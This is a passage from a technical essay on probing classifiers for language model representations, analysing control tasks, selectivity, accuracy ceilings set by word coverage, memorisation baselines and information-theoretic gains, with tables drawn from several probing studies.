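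The cut also lowers the accuracy ceiling, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types. The sentences that Nguyen and colleagues used average about 24 words, so Hewitt and Liang's three training sets contain roughly 950,000, 95,000 and 9,500 tokens. These are close to three of the sample sizes for which Brants reports unseen rates, which gives approximate ceilings for *q* = 0.13:

| Training sentences | Approximate tokens | Unseen tokens | Ceiling |
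|---|---|---|---|
| 39,832 | 950,000 | 2.9% | 97.5% |
| 4,000 | 95,000 | 9.8% | 91.5% |
| 400 | 9,500 | 26.8% | 76.7% |

A lower ceiling on the control task tends to raise selectivity. This follows from the formula; Hewitt and Liang do not report it. Their chart shows linguistic accuracy and selectivity for each training size, but not coverage.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a probe always gets 95 per cent of seen tokens right on the control task and guesses as well as possible on unseen tokens. Suppose its linguistic accuracy is 97, 96 and 95 per cent at the three sizes. Its control accuracy would then be 92.6, 87.0 and 73.0 per cent, and its selectivity would rise from 4.4 to 9.0 and then 22.0 points. The whole increase would come from unseen words, since the probe would memorise seen words equally well at every size.

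Even a lookup table would appear to become more selective with less training data. Zhang and Bowman report that giving each word its most frequent training tag is 89.9 per cent accurate with all the training data, 88.6 with a tenth and 81.8 with a hundredth. Subtracting the ceilings above gives selectivities of about −7.6, −2.9 and 5.1 points, an increase of nearly 13 points. The two sets of figures come from slightly different data, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. But selectivity should not rise when this method has less training data, because the method can only memorise words.

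Hewitt and Liang's conclusion about sample size may still be right. A probe can often infer a new word's part of speech from its representation, whereas it can learn a word's random label only if that word appears in the training data. In that sense the control task does need more samples. But this difference exists for any probe, however well it memorises, so it is not evidence that training on less data made the probe less able to memorise.

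Reporting coverage and control accuracy on seen tokens at each training size would separate the effects. If accuracy on seen tokens stays the same as the training set shrinks, the drop in control accuracy comes from coverage. If it falls, the probe is also worse at memorising the words in its training set. In the example above, if selectivity at 400 sentences had been 40 points instead of 22, control accuracy would have been 55 per cent, with at most 3.5 points from guessing. The probe would then have labelled only about 70 per cent of seen tokens correctly, compared with 95 per cent at full size.

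Another solution is to score all the probes only on evaluation tokens whose types occur in the smallest training set. Coverage is then 100 per cent at every training set size, and any change in control accuracy must come from the probe. The drawback is that these types are mostly common words, so the results provide little evidence about rare ones.

Comparisons at a single training size avoid this problem because coverage depends on the files, not the language model. The probes on Zhang and Bowman's trained and random networks had the same unseen words at each size, so differences in coverage cannot explain why the random network lost so much more accuracy. The trained network's representations must have helped the probe learn tags from few examples.

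One experiment on real tags suggests that training on less data may make a probe rely more on words it was trained on. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* compares a probe's accuracy on words that appeared in its training data with its accuracy on similarly rare words that did not. The probes predict Czech parts of speech from a translation model's contextual representations. As the training data grew from 50 to 30,000 sentences, the gap fell from 4.4 points to 1.6 for an MLP probe and from 3.3 points to zero for a linear probe. More training data seems to have helped these probes learn a pattern that also worked for new words, although the comparison leaves out the most frequent words, which almost always occur in both halves of the data.

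## How close do trained probes come to the ceiling?

In the experiments that introduced control tasks, the probe that memorised best came within 3.5 points of the Penn Treebank's accuracy ceiling of about 97.5 per cent, while a linear probe fell 26 points short. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, once with the corpus's real tags and once with random labels. They compared a linear probe with MLP-1, which has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and MLP-2, which has two such layers.

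| Probe | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Points below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| MLP-1, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| MLP-2, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| MLP-1, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| MLP-2, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
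| MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| MLP-2, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 15.8 |

Tagging accuracy varies by half a point across the nine probes, but control accuracy varies by 30 points. Guessing adds at most 0.4 of a point on average, so nearly all the control accuracy comes from remembered words. If 97.1 per cent of the evaluation tokens were seen in training, MLP-2 with dropout labelled about 96.5 per cent of those tokens correctly, and the default linear probe labelled about 73 per cent correctly.

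ELMo's first layer represents each token with 1,024 numbers, which may explain why a linear probe can memorise many words but not all of them. If each word type had one fixed vector, and these vectors were linearly independent, a linear probe could fit any labels for about a thousand types. It is not guaranteed to do so for the tens of thousands of types in the Treebank. But a thousand common types would cover much of the text, since even a sample of a thousand training tokens covers about half of new text. MLP-1 has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, so it has far more capacity to memorise rare words.

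### Selectivity and its lowest value

Selectivity subtracts control accuracy from linguistic accuracy, and the ceiling limits how much there is to subtract. The lowest expected selectivity is therefore the linguistic accuracy minus the ceiling. Adding and subtracting the ceiling splits selectivity into two parts:

selectivity = (linguistic accuracy − ceiling) + (ceiling − control accuracy).

For the default MLP-1 probe, these parts are −0.2 and 4.7 points, which add up to the published selectivity of 4.5. With the same tagging accuracy, a perfect memoriser would have a selectivity of −0.2, and a probe that could only guess on the control task would have a selectivity of about 84. The MLP probe is therefore near the bottom of the possible range, and the linear probe is less than a third of the way up.

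On the Treebank, the ceiling is very close to the probes' tagging accuracy, so the first part of the sum is nearly zero and selectivity almost equals the shortfall in memorisation. This isn't true of every corpus. If tagging accuracy were 97 per cent and the ceiling 90, even a probe that memorised the control labels perfectly would have a selectivity of seven points.

Hewitt and Liang conclude that researchers should be cautious when using an MLP probe's accuracy to draw conclusions about a representation. The MLP probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, and they think this may be because it is better able to fit labels.

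### Dependency edges

The results for dependency edge prediction are less clear-cut. Hewitt and Liang replace the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each candidate word *j* as the head of word *i* by computing *h*_jᵀ*Ah*_i from the two words' representations and a trained matrix *A*. Each cell below gives accuracy on real dependencies, then control accuracy, with selectivity in brackets.

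| Probe | Default | Dropout | Setting chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 (6.6) | 90.4 / 73.7 (16.7) | 91.0 / 83.1 (7.9) |
| MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 (−0.7) | 93.8 / 93.1 (0.7) | 90.5 / 84.3 (6.2) |
| MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 (1.9) | 94.7 / 93.5 (1.3) | 92.8 / 89.8 (3.0) |

The article's running text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is its figure with dropout.

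The default MLP-1 probe has negative selectivity, meaning it learned the random attachment rules slightly better than the grammar. This is not a sign of error, because with coverage of 97.1 per cent and a chance rate of about 37 per cent, the control task's ceiling is roughly 98 per cent, and selectivity could have been as low as −6. Real dependencies are also harder than part-of-speech tags, while the probe has only three rules to remember in the control task instead of 45 labels.

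Here the MLP probes are clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo contains some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract, and that an MLP probe may sometimes be the better choice. The case for MLP-1 is weakened by their own results. Once they had restrained it until its control accuracy was close to the bilinear probe's (84.3 against 83.1), it was half a point less accurate than the bilinear probe on real dependencies. MLP-2 stayed ahead by nearly two points, but it also remained much better at the control task.

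### Which restraints reduce memorisation?

Researchers had long tried to keep probes simple, but Hewitt and Liang found no systematic study of how to do so. They tested six methods. Four gave high selectivity with little loss of accuracy on at least one of the two tasks when used at the right settings. The other two, dropout and early stopping, did not do so reliably.

Narrowing the probe worked best for tagging. A rank-10 linear probe compresses the representation into ten numbers, then computes all 45 scores from them. An MLP probe with ten hidden units also compresses the representation into ten numbers, but sets the negative ones to zero. For MLP-1, going from 1,000 hidden units to ten cut control accuracy by 12 points and tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden units, are much larger than the task requires.

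Probes with the same number of weights can differ in how well they memorise. Apart from bias terms, the rank-10 linear probe and the ten-unit MLP-1 probe have the same number, about 10,700, but the MLP-1 probe scored 80.6 per cent on the control task and the linear probe scored 64.0. The MLP-1 probe sets negative numbers to zero, which evidently helps a good deal in separating words with unrelated labels.

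Dropout, the most popular restraint in probing studies, randomly sets some of the numbers in a network to zero during training. With 40 per cent dropout, control accuracy on tagging rose for both MLP probes, and MLP-2 reached 94.1 per cent, the closest any probe in the table came to the ceiling. This is probably because dropout helps a network perform well on new examples, which in a control task are mostly familiar words in new sentences. However, dropout lowered the control accuracy of the linear and bilinear probes.

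Early stopping ends training after a fixed number of steps. The default was 100,000 steps, or about 40 passes through the data, and the shortest run was 1,500, less than one pass. Stopping earlier had little effect on selectivity in tagging, but it made the MLP probes more selective on dependencies. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised selectivity on dependencies, but only at certain strengths. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity in tagging, partly by lowering the ceiling.

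Hewitt and Liang warn that none of the methods worked over a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP probe requires searching over settings. They picked the settings in the table by hand and report results on the development sentences, so the probes may look slightly better than they would on fresh data. That effect is too small to explain the differences of 12 points or more in control accuracy.

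### How easily can a probe read the word?

A probe can fall short of the ceiling because it lacks the capacity to store a label for every word type, or because the representation does not clearly identify the word. A single control score does not separate these two causes. An experimenter can see the effect of the representation by keeping the probe the same and changing the layer or the network.

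Hewitt and Liang did this with three sets of representations: ELMo's first layer, its second layer, and an untrained network. The untrained network takes ELMo's trained vectors for single words and mixes in context with random weights. They report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives control accuracy:

| Representation | Linear: tagging | Linear: control | MLP-1: tagging | MLP-1: control |
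|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

All three have the same words and therefore the same ceiling. Each column also uses the same kind of probe, so the differences in control accuracy must come mainly from how easily the probe can read the word. MLP-1 gets within two points of the ceiling on the untrained network but is more than nine points below it on ELMo's second layer, even though it has just as many weights for storing labels. For dependency probes, MLP-1's control accuracy falls in the same order, from 95.5 to 93.5 and then 88.1 per cent.

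Several earlier studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which seemed to show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang therefore offer an alternative hypothesis, that the first layer's advantage may come from word identity being easier to read there. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech more fully.

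Hewitt and Liang are bolder about the comparison with the untrained network, which supports tagging almost as well as the second layer does. They deny that this means the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. They argue that probes on the second layer cannot rely on word identity to the same extent, so they must be using something that emerged in training. The direction of this argument is sound, but its force is limited because word identity remained available to the linear probe. Its control accuracy was 65.2 per cent, which means it still recalled the right label for about two thirds of seen tokens.

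Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but on dependency prediction the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Its control accuracy is nearly five points lower on the second layer, but its accuracy on real dependencies falls slightly more.

A random network does not always make words easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* compared the trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, with a copy whose weights were all randomly reset. It used three methods, a linear probe, an MLP probe and prompting. For prompting, the experimenters trained 200 artificial input vectors, placed them before the text, and had the frozen model output the label. Each cell gives tagging accuracy, then control accuracy.

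| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

On the random network, prompting learned almost nothing. Always giving the most common control label would have been right 6.6 per cent of the time. On the trained network, prompting learned the control task better than either probe, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the three. The two usual checks therefore gave conflicting results about which method learns least on its own. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe's own abilities. If that were true, control accuracy should not depend much on the network, but switching from the trained network to the random one lowered it by 67 points for prompting, 24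 for the MLP probe and 13 for the linear probe.

Hewitt and Liang's untrained ELMo network kept its trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 kept no trained weights. This difference may explain why the untrained network gave the highest control accuracy for ELMo but not for GPT-2. The two GPT-2 probes also had different inputs. The linear probe received only the last layer, while the MLP probe received a learned mixture of all 12. The MLP probe's 21-point advantage on the control task may come as much from more readable input as from its hidden layer.

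### Word identity in newer models

Later models show a much larger effect of depth than ELMo does. For each noun, verb and adjective in an English corpus, Li and Subramani trained probes to predict one of eight inflectional categories, such as plural or past tense. They also gave each word form a random category as a control. Subtracting their selectivity figures from their accuracy figures gives the linear probe's control accuracy, in per cent, at five depths:

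| Model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 58.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 92.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |

The probe's accuracy on real inflection stayed between 91 and 98 per cent at all these points. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent over the first quarter of the network, while control accuracy almost halved. Near-complete memorisation could therefore explain a high inflection score at the start of the network, but deeper in, the probe must be using something that words with the same inflection share.

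The choice of probe still matters in these models. An MLP probe with only 64 hidden units had a control accuracy of 80.2 per cent at the start of BERT-Base, 22 points above the linear probe. Li and Subramani found linear probes at least as selective as MLP probes in most models and layers, but for inflection in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the MLP probe was more selective at every depth from a quarter of the way through the model to the end.

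In the Gemma and Llama rows, control accuracy drops, partly recovers, and drops again. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* when they directly measured how well each token's identity could be read. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two models built to represent the meaning of whole texts. At each layer, they trained a linear map to turn a token's representation back into its initial vector, then checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the result. They trained the maps on 50-token sequences from Wikipedia.

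This design measures how readable a token's identity is without requiring the linear map to store an arbitrary label for each word, because the model's own input vectors serve as the list of answers. The map can in principle identify a token that never occurred in its training data, so training coverage doesn't cap its accuracy. Rizwan and colleagues found that identity was highly readable in the earliest layers and least readable around the middle of the network. Readability then partly recovered before declining near the end. They caution against the common view that layers move smoothly from wording to meaning. However, their tokens are subwords, and a nonlinear probe might recover identities that a linear map misses.

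Training a model also seems to make words harder for a probe to identify. Li and Subramani probed versions of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B saved at different stages of training to predict each word's lexeme. Accuracy was higher on early versions than on later ones, while selectivity generally rose during training. The first Pythia version was saved after a single training step, when the weights were still nearly random, so these results seem to conflict with the low scores on random GPT-2. The fitting method may matter, because Li and Subramani computed the best linear probe exactly, while the GPT-2 probes learned in small steps over one pass through the data. Those probes may not have trained long enough to identify words from random vectors.

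### When the real task is itself memorisation

The lexeme probes had much lower selectivity than the inflection probes. Li and Subramani describe it as near zero and take this as a sign of memorisation, although their linear probes reached 18 points in English. Selectivity is low mainly because the lexeme task has almost the same structure as its control. The correct answer for "table" is just a label for that word, whatever its inflection. A probe has to learn this label from examples, as it does a random one, and it cannot predict the label of a lexeme that was absent from its training data.

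The two tasks differ when a lexeme has several forms. "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme label but have unrelated control labels, so the probe has more to remember in the control task. If this explanation is right, selectivity should be zero in a language with one form per lexeme and should grow with the number of forms. We can check this using Li and Subramani's figures for six languages. The table uses the linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, and the number of forms per lexeme comes from the counts for each dataset.

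| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Five of the six languages fit well. The exception is Turkish, which has by far the smallest dataset, with about 21,000 words. An MLP probe on the same Turkish representations had a selectivity of 12.8 points, though it identified only 64 per cent of lexemes, against 88 per cent for the linear probe. Near-zero selectivity in Chinese is weak evidence about the model, since any representation that lets a probe distinguish words would produce it.

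Languages also differ greatly in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, which trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on part-of-speech tags in six languages. The study covered seven language models and reports the selectivity of the best layer in each:

| Language | Lowest of seven models | Highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | −0.8 | 7.6 |
| Hausa | 9.8 | 26.6 |
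| Swahili | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Naija Pidgin | 14.6 | 27.3 |
| Luganda | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| isiXhosa | 30.9 | 43.1 |

Selectivity was generally low in early layers, rose through the middle ones, and dipped slightly at the end, much as in the English experiments. The study treats selectivity as a measure of what a model has learned about a language. It attributes the low Igbo figures to the models' training data containing little text from Igbo's language family.

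AfriBERTa, one of the seven models, had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet its selectivity was 30.9 points in isiXhosa and only 18.8 in Swahili, which it was trained on. Its isiXhosa selectivity was also higher than any model's in any of the other five languages. A lower ceiling in isiXhosa could explain this, because the language joins prefixes, stems and suffixes into long written words, and many of the words in the evaluation data will be unseen.

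Models probed on the same language share a ceiling. In isiXhosa, XLM-R-large, a model trained on 100 languages, had a selectivity of 38.2 points. Nguni-XLMR-large, which was trained further on isiXhosa and three related languages, reached 43.1. The 4.9-point difference cannot come from coverage, but it could reflect a change in how easily the probe reads each word.

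## What would a memorising probe score on the linguistic task itself?

A probe that stores one tag per word type is right about 90 to 92 per cent of the time on the Penn Treebank's real part-of-speech tags. On the control task for the same text, its accuracy ceiling is about 97.5 per cent. It scores lower on the real tags because a word's tag can change with the sentence, so the stored tag is sometimes wrong.

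Hewitt and Liang's linear probe has a tagging accuracy of 97.2 per cent, just under the ceiling. Remembered words could not explain the whole score, because a memorising probe would score five to seven points lower on the real tags.

To calculate a memorising probe's score, let *n*_v be the number of evaluation tokens of a seen type *v*, and let *r*_v be the share of them whose tag is the one *v* had most often in training. With *N* evaluation tokens in total and a share *g* of correct guesses on unseen tokens,

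score = Σ (*n*_v/*N*) *r*_v + (1 − *c*)*g*,

where the sum runs over the seen types. This score is the type-majority baseline. Jurafsky and Martin advise researchers always to compare a classifier with a baseline at least this good.

Suppose "love" occurs 18 times as a noun and 12 times as a verb in the training text, so the probe stores "noun". The evaluation text has 100 tokens. Ten are "love", six of them nouns and four verbs. Another 87 are words seen in training that always have the same tag, and three are unseen words. The probe labels the unseen words "noun" and gets one right. Its score is 6 + 87 + 1, or 94 per cent. On a control task it would get all ten tokens of "love" right, so it would score 98 per cent if it again got one unseen word right. If "love" had been mostly a verb in the training text, the probe would have stored "verb" and scored 92 per cent on the real tags.

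Since *r*_v is at most 1, the sum is at most the coverage *c*, and the score is at most *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*. This bound equals the ceiling if guesses are right equally often in both tasks (*g* = *q*).

Unseen words are mostly names, compounds and figures, and hardly ever words like "of", so the probability of guessing their real tags correctly can be higher than *q*. Suppose a third of the Treebank's unseen tokens were singular proper nouns, the probe guessed that tag for every unseen token, and no seen word were ambiguous. The probe would then score 97.1 + 2.9 × 0.33, or 98.1 per cent, which is above the control task's ceiling.

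In practice, ambiguity lowers the score much more than lucky guesses can raise it. Jurafsky and Martin put the baseline at about 92 per cent on the last three sections of the Wall Street Journal text. If guesses are right 13 per cent of the time, unseen words account for about 2.5 of the eight missing points. The other 5.5 points come from seen words used with a less common tag. Word types with several tags make up 55 per cent of tokens, so the stored tag must be right for about nine in ten of these tokens.

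Other tasks depend more on the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues compare "love is blind" with "greed can blind love". "Love" is a noun in both, so a probe that memorised one part of speech per word could label it correctly both times. But it is the subject of the first sentence and the direct object of the second, so a probe that memorised one grammatical role per word would label it correctly at most once.

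### When spelling helps with new words

A probe that has learned that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs can correctly tag "hesitantly", which is always an adverb, even if the word never occurred in training. Such a probe does more than memorise, because it applies a rule to many word types, and its accuracy on unseen words can be far above chance.

Adams and colleagues tested how much word endings reveal on their own. They cut every word in the LOB corpus of English to its last few letters, then trained a tagger on these endings and on the tag of the preceding word. The tagger was 83.9 per cent accurate with two letters, 91.2 per cent with three and 94.6 per cent with four. Earlier taggers that used whole words and guessed the tags of unseen ones had scored between 90 and 95.4 per cent.

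The benefit is larger in languages with lower coverage. Brants reports that the TnT tagger got 89.0 per cent of unseen tokens right in the German NEGRA corpus and 85.5 per cent in English. Errors on unseen words lowered its overall accuracy by 0.4 of a point in English and 1.3 points in German. A memorising probe with a 13 per cent chance of guessing right would have lost 2.5 points in English and 10.4 in German.

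A probe on ELMo can use spelling too, because ELMo builds its word vectors from letters. The probe could tag "hesitantly" correctly from its "-ly" ending, even if the vector contained nothing about the rest of the sentence. A score above the type-majority baseline therefore does not prove that a representation encodes a word's role in its sentence.

### What probes learn from untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman compared the type-majority baseline with probes on trained and untrained networks. They trained LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, on one of four jobs: language modelling, translating English into German, predicting an adjacent sentence, or reproducing the input sentence. They left other LSTMs with random weights, then froze all the networks and trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units on two tasks.

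One task was part-of-speech tagging with the Treebank's 45 tags. The other was supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), where a word's supertag shows which phrases it combines with and what they form together. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP. The forward slash means the word combines with a noun phrase (NP) on its right, here "the office". The backslash means the result combines with a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence (S). In "She was running", "running" has no object, so its supertag would be S\NP, but its part of speech would be the same. Storing one label per word works much less well for supertagging than for part-of-speech tagging, because there are 1,327 supertags and many depend on nearby words.

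The table shows the probe's accuracy when it is trained on all, a tenth, or a hundredth of its labelled sentences. The language model in the last two rows processes text in both directions and was trained on 63 million sentences.

| Source of the answer | Tags: all data | Tags: 10% | Tags: 1% | Supertags: all data | Supertags: 10% | Supertags: 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-majority baseline | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
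| Untrained word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Language model's word vectors | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Language model, first layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

The baseline for tags is about two points below Jurafsky and Martin's figure. Part of the gap may come from Zhang and Bowman's placeholder for words outside their vocabulary. The placeholder has a single stored tag, although the words it replaces have different tags.

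Each word type's untrained vector is a fixed list of random numbers. Probes trained on these vectors with all the data score within 0.3 of a point of the baseline on both tasks, so they have in effect learned a lookup table.

Zhang and Bowman describe the baseline as an upper bound for probes on word vectors, but a probe on the language model's word vectors exceeds it. With 1 per cent of the data, that probe tags words with 89.7 per cent accuracy, against 81.8 for the baseline. These vectors contain no context, so the advantage must come from similarities between words. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so a probe can tag an unseen word like the words it resembles. With all the data, few words are unseen and the advantage shrinks to 0.7 of a point.

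More surprisingly, probes on the untrained LSTM's first layer beat the baseline by 3.8 points on tags and 13.8 on supertags, even though its weights are random and it has learned no grammar. Probes on the trained language model beat it by 6.8 and 21.4 points, so more than half of the improvement over single-word memorisation is available without training the network.

On supertags, the untrained LSTM scored slightly higher than the 84.9 per cent reached by a trained language model that reads only from left to right. The untrained network reads in both directions, and a supertag often depends on the words that follow. With 1 per cent of the data, however, the left-to-right model was 15 points ahead.

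The difference between the two networks is clearer when the probe has less data. On supertags, the trained model's lead over the baseline stays between 21 and 22 points at all three data sizes. The untrained network's lead falls from 13.8 points to 8.7, and with 1 per cent of the data the network scores below the baseline, by 1.4 points on supertags and 7.3 on tags.

A network can also encode words in a form that a probe can't easily read, which prevents the probe from working as a lookup table. One LSTM trained to reproduce its input did so almost perfectly, but a probe on its second layer scored only 70.2 per cent on tagging with all the data, nearly 20 points below the baseline.

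### Memorising combinations of words

Zhang and Bowman suggest that probes on the untrained network recover neighbouring words from each vector and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. Random weights still mix information from the surrounding words into the vector, so a probe could learn that "love" after "to" is a verb even when the network is untrained.

A probe can exceed the single-word limit by memorising pairs of words. In the example with ten tokens of "love", suppose three of the four verbs follow "to", and "to love" also occurred in training. A table of word pairs would label these three correctly. For pairs missing from the training data, it would use the tag stored for the single word. It would get nine tokens of "love" right instead of six, and its overall score would rise from 94 to 97 per cent.

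Such a table needs a lot of data, because any particular pair is rarer than either of its words. This fits the untrained network's steep decline. Only about 9,500 training tokens will contain few of the combinations in the evaluation text, and mixing in neighbouring words makes the word itself harder to identify.

To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector. For "I love NLP", a probe might receive the vector for "NLP" and have to answer "I", the word two places earlier. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the Wall Street Journal text. Probes on untrained networks were more accurate than those on any trained network. Probes on first layers were more accurate for immediate neighbours, while those on second layers tended to be more accurate for more distant words.

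They conclude that trained networks capture real syntactic features, since probes on them tag more accurately even though the neighbouring words are harder to identify. This is good evidence that more readable neighbours do not explain the trained networks' lead. But the test leaves out the most frequent words, such as "the" and "to", which are often the most useful clues to the next word's tag. It also marks the probe wrong for picking a similar word. If a vector showed only that the preceding word was "the", "a" or "this", a probe would often fail to identify the word but could still predict that a noun or an adjective comes next.

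In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes with 64 hidden units to identify words up to three places away, using 43,124 training examples from English web text. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The BERT row uses the best layer for each distance, and the last two columns average the left and right sides.

| Representation | Word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two away | Three away |
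|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, word vectors | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

Kunz and Kuhlmann treat a probe's accuracy in identifying the word itself as an upper bound on its accuracy in identifying the neighbouring words. Much of the shortfall from 100 per cent probably comes from words that never occur among the training answers, which the probe cannot learn to name. Judging by Brants's rates of unseen words, a loss of about 15 per cent would be unsurprising with this much training text. BERT's 62.3 per cent for the next word is then nearly three quarters of what the probe could achieve.

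These results lead them to the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that no common baseline can reject it. A control task measures how well a probe memorises words, and fixed word vectors contain no context. An untrained network contains context, but a trained one may beat it by storing the same words in a form the probe can use more easily. For GPT-style models, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the context is almost surely preserved, so the question is how easily a probe can use it.

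The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why lower layers are often best for parts of speech and middle layers for sentence structure, a pattern researchers often take as evidence that networks analyse language in stages. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to read from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away from layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech tagging mostly needs close neighbours, while sentence structure needs more distant ones, so readable context alone could produce this pattern.

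A small training set does not reliably show which representation contains grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between two connected words, using either BERT's sixth layer or its input layer, which has no context. With up to 1,024 training examples, the input layer gave higher accuracy. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes on the input layer learned easy relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun. Zhang and Bowman's trained networks still outperformed untrained ones with little data, but their smallest training set was about nine times as large.

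Removing evaluation examples that a memorising probe could answer is another way to separate trained networks from random ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, did this for 17 datasets, using BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT) and copies of both with random weights. In 11 of the datasets, accuracy fell further for the random networks than for the trained ones. When the task was to divide sentences into short phrases, an MLP probe lost 10 per cent of its original accuracy on trained BERT and 32 per cent on the random copy.

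This supports the view that probes on random networks rely more on remembered examples. However, the filter may remove too much. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say it removes items that occur in training with only one label, which they put at 97.1 per cent for Treebank tagging. That is about the share of Treebank tokens whose words appear in training at all, whereas only 45 per cent of tokens belong to word types with a single tag. The remaining examples may therefore be mostly unseen words, with few seen words that need context.

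### How much does the sentence add to the word?

Pimentel and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a contextual representation adds beyond what the word type gives. The entropy H(*T*) is the average uncertainty about a word's tag before anything is known about the word. It is 3.61 bits in their English data, which use 16 broad tags. H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation *R* is known, so H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*) is the information that *R* provides about the tag.

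They compare this with the information left after applying a control function, which turns a representation into something simpler. Their control functions identify the word type and replace the contextual vector with a fixed vector for that type. Unlike a control task, a control function keeps the real labels and strips the context from the representation. The gain is the information lost in this step:

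gain = H(*T* | **c**(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*),

where **c** is the control function. Processing a vector cannot add information, so the true gain is never negative.

One control function returns a one-hot vector, so it is the closest counterpart to the type-majority baseline. The other returns a fastText vector, which comes from a model trained on large amounts of text and also draws on the word's letters. In English, the remaining uncertainty about the tag is 0.64 bits with one-hot vectors, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with multilingual BERT. BERT's gain is therefore 0.41 bits (11.4 per cent of the tag entropy) over one-hot vectors and 0.16 bits (4.4 per cent) over fastText.

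For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives BERT's gains in eleven languages as percentages of the entropy. The last column is for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on.

| Language | Training tokens for tags | Tags: gain over one-hot | Tags: gain over fastText | Dependency labels: gain over fastText |
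|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 14.0 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 17.1 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 8.0 | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 27.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 23.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 31.4 | −3.5 | 1.6 |
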